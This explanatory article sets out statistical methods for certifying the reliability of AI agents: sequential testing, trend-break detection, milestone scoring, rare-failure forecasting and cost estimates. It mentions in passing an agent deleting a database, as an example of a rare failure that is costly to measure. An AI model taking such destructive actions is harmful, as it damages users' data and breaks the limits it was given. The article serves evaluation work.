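A fixed plan wastes runs when the answer is obvious early. Wald's sequential test, developed in the 1940s for factory quality control, lets the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It compares two reliability values, here 99% and 95%. Each success adds ln(0.99/0.95), or 0.041, to a running score, and each failure adds ln(0.01/0.05), or −1.609. With a 5% chance of error on each side, the evaluator chooses 99% when the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.944, and 95% when it falls to −2.944.

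An agent with no failures reaches the upper limit after 72 tasks. A failure adds about 39 to the number of successes it needs. The test decides against an agent that fails two of the first eight tasks or three of the first 48. Wald's approximate formula gives an average test length of about 107 tasks for an agent with 99% reliability and about 64 for one with 95%. The figure of 64 is somewhat low because the formula ignores how far a failure can carry the score past the lower limit. A fixed-length test with the same limits on error always takes 181 tasks.

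Passing the fixed test shows, with 95% confidence, that an agent's reliability is above 95%. The sequential test chooses between 95% and 99%, though the agent's true reliability may be neither. An agent with 97% reliability would get the verdict "99%" about a third of the time. Seventy-two straight successes are therefore good evidence that an agent's reliability is above 95%, but proving 99% takes 299. The sequential test needs 13 more straight successes than the 59-task fixed test because an agent can still pass it after a failure.

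*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes using Wald's test on AI agents, with a third verdict of "inconclusive" for when the money runs out before the test reaches a decision. In the paper's experiments, this cut the number of runs by 78%. The experiments tested whether an agent had got worse after a change, on three fairly simple scenarios, so the reduction may not carry over to day-long tasks.

Other stopping rules end testing once the estimate is precise enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool of this kind from the UK AI Security Institute. It would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs in nine trials, with little change in the scores. But the interval in those trials could be almost five percentage points wide, enough to contain both 95% and 99%. The tool also stops less readily when success rates fall below 1%, so as not to miss a rare success. Someone certifying reliability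 needs the same caution near 100%, where a rare failure matters. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of more efficient testing methods, warns that early stopping is reliable only with a valid sequential rule. Watching the average and stopping when it looks good is not a valid rule.

### What to report beside the average

Two agents with the same average can be very different to work with, so the evaluator should also report how many tasks each agent completes dependably. Proving 95% reliability on a single task takes 59 runs, which is rarely practical. A statistical model fitted to a few runs of every task can estimate the share of tasks an agent completes dependably, but it can't establish that the agent is dependable on any particular task.

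To compare an old model with a new one, the evaluator can count how many tasks moved from occasional to repeatable success. In this invented example, each model attempts the same 60 tasks five times:

| Old model | New model never succeeds | Sometimes succeeds | Always succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never succeeds | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Sometimes succeeds | 2 | 9 | 14 |
| Always succeeds | 0 | 3 | 12 |

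Fourteen tasks went from occasional to repeatable success, and three went from repeatable to occasional. Some movement is luck. If an unchanged agent has an 80% chance of success on each task, about 22% of tasks will seem to move from "sometimes" to "always", and another 22% will seem to move back. The evaluator should therefore report both directions. Luck alone would produce a split as uneven as 14 to 3 only about 1% of the time.

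Results by task length and type show where the agent is reliable, but small groups support only weak claims. If the 59 tasks include four types with about 15 tasks each, 15 successes out of 15 show only that reliability on that type is above 82%. Showing reliability above 95% on each type would require 59 tasks of each.

The main test allows no interventions, so measuring how much help an agent needs requires a second set of runs in which a person may step in. Suppose two agents each finish 80% of day-long tasks alone. If the first needs a two-minute correction on each remaining task and the second needs someone to redo the whole eight-hour job, the first requires an average of 24 seconds of human time per task and the second requires 96 minutes.

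### Looking for a break across models

A model can pass the 95% test at the end of a perfectly smooth trend. To find out whether the improvement was sudden, the evaluator needs a series of models tested on the same tasks. A simple version fits

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *J*,

where *y* is the logarithm of the model's time horizon, *t* is its release date, and the jump *J* applies only to models released after a stated date. For a change of pace, the evaluator lets the slope *b* change at that date instead. The question is whether the extra term improves the fit by more than chance would.

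With few models, a test can detect only a very large jump. Suppose a developer releases 12 models at equal intervals, and measurements scatter around the trend by half a doubling, or about 40%. If the evaluator chooses the midpoint as the break date in advance, a jump must be about 3.6-fold for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 24 models, a 2.3-fold jump is enough.

Evaluators usually look for a break after seeing the chart, which makes false alarms more likely. With twelve models, there are nine possible break dates that leave at least two models on each side. Testing every date at the 5% level could produce a false alarm up to 37% of the time. Evaluators can correct for this by simulating many smooth trends with the same scatter as the data, finding the strongest break in each, and accepting the observed break only if it is stronger than 95% of them. Economists routinely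 make this kind of correction, but it is rare in published charts of AI progress.

Changing the task suite can also create a false break. METR's larger January suite lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5. An analyst who had rerun only that GPT-4 model and rescaled the new results to match its old estimate would have seen GPT-5's estimate jump 3.7-fold, even though the model had not changed. The evaluator should therefore rerun several old models on the new tasks, including the strongest, and avoid changing the suite near a suspected break.

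Even with a fixed suite, the time horizon can jump when ability has improved only a little, because some tenfold increases take far less improvement than others. Nguyen and Fithian suggest also plotting each model's success rate at fixed task lengths, such as 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. If the horizon rises from four minutes to 15 while all of these rates barely change, the rise is mostly a result of the time-horizon scale.

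### Early signs

Scoring milestones can show whether an agent that fails the full test is close to passing it. Khanal and colleagues divided every task into three to six weighted parts. In a task to stop a program making too many database queries, finding the cause was worth 25%, reducing the queries 35%, keeping the data intact 20% and passing the tests 20%. An agent that reduced the queries but corrupted the data could still score 60%, so the evaluator should report each milestone separately. The most useful warning is a growing share of runs that fail at only one milestone, since a single improvement could then turn many failures into successes.

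Running the same task many times can reveal a success rate too low to show up in one or two attempts. Further training often turns occasional successes into repeatable ones, so three successes in 100 attempts suggest that a later version may be dependable. If all 100 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%.

Evaluators can also pause a run halfway, plant an error such as a wrong value in a file or a broken dependency, and see whether the agent finds and repairs it. If only uncaught errors ruin a run, an agent that repairs 80% of its errors has a horizon five times as long as one that repairs none. But an agent that repairs 40 of 50 planted errors could have a true repair rate anywhere from 66% to 90%, which corresponds to a horizon three to ten times as long. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than the agent's own, so evaluators should copy them from earlier failed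 runs.

The last sign is whether the agent can detect its own failures. Suppose it completes 80% of tasks correctly, flags 80% of its failures and wrongly flags 5% of its successes. Of every 100 tasks, it leaves 80 unflagged, and 76 of those are correct. A user could then accept the unflagged work at 95% reliability and check only the other 20 tasks. The evaluator can test for that reliability with the same sample sizes, counting only unflagged tasks. If none of those fail, the test would take about 74 tasks in all, including the flagged ones. Agents have so far been poor at detecting their own failures, and GPT-5.2 was hardly better than guessing on airline tasks.

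All four measures are easy to add to a test, but there is little evidence yet on how far ahead of a crossing any of them changes.

### Failures too rare to observe

Showing directly that an agent deletes a database in fewer than one in 10,000 jobs would take almost 30,000 runs without a deletion. At $200 per run, this would cost about $6 million.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate such risks from smaller tests. They measure the probability *p* that each query produces a harmful answer, even when *p* is tiny, and look at how the highest *p* grows with the number of queries. The highest value of −ln(−ln *p*) rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

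In practice, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln *p* by the same factor, where *p* is the worst query's chance of getting a harmful answer. Suppose *p* is 0.1% for the worst query in 100 and 1% for the worst in 1,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, *p* is forecast to be 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000.

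When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. They did not test what happens when users start asking different kinds of questions, and they studied short answers rather than long tasks. With agents, the method could take more runs than the direct test. Running 1,000 tasks 100 times each to estimate the probabilities, for example, would take 100,000 runs, over three times as many. Freezing an agent just before a risky action and repeating only the next step would take less computation.

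Later methods make the failure more common and then correct for the increase. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to write it. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

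The correction is much harder for long runs, because the weights multiply at every step. If the two models differ by 1% at each of 1,000 steps, always in the same direction, the weight is off by a factor of about 21,000, and a few runs can determine the whole estimate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns of extreme weights when the altered model seldom produces some of the original's failures. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids a second model by sampling only from the original and devoting more of the samples to beginnings that seem likely to end in failure. This may suit agents better, since an evaluator can copy a half-finished run, but all of these methods are still research proposals for runs that long.

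### What the test costs

Pilditch notes that a single task in some agent benchmarks uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. People's time can cost even more. The table uses assumed figures of $100 an hour for an expert's time, eight hours for the expert to do each task, two hours to review the agent's version, and $200 for each run.

| | 59 tasks | 299 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts do the tasks | $47,200 | $239,200 |
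| Experts review the results | $11,800 | $59,800 |
| Agent runs | $11,800 | $59,800 |
| Total | $70,800 | $358,800 |

The evaluator can avoid most of the work of creating and timing jobs by using ones that staff have already finished and timed, as long as the solutions are not public. Automatic tests can reject bad work before an expert sees it, but a nearly reliable agent produces little bad work, so experts still have to read almost everything.

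At this level of reliability, even rare review mistakes can change the result. If reviewers wrongly reject 1% of good work, a 99%-reliable agent's chance of passing all 59 tasks falls from 55% to about 31%. AI reviewers are cheaper than human ones, but asking the same one repeatedly adds little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth fewer than two independent ratings.

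Evaluators can also save money by stopping a run once its outcome seems clear. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts outcomes from a run's first steps, using records of other agents on the same benchmark, and almost exactly reproduced the ranking of 16 agents. That is useful for a leaderboard but risky for detecting a crossing. An agent that has newly learned to recover from a bad start would at first look like older agents that failed, so the method could miss the change the evaluator is looking for.

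If each run lasts a day, a sequential test with 110 tasks takes almost four months when the evaluator runs them one by one, and by then the developer may have released a new model. Running ten tasks in parallel shortens the test to 11 days. If the evaluator checks the score only after each batch of ten, the chance of wrongly accepting a 95%-reliable agent stays at about 5%, though the test takes a few extra runs.

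The test is worth its price only if it could replace enough checking. A company that spends two hours reviewing each of 1,000 similar jobs a year would recover the $70,800 cost in a little over four months, not counting any failures that slip through. A team with 50 such jobs a year would need seven years, so it would do better to keep reviewing the work.
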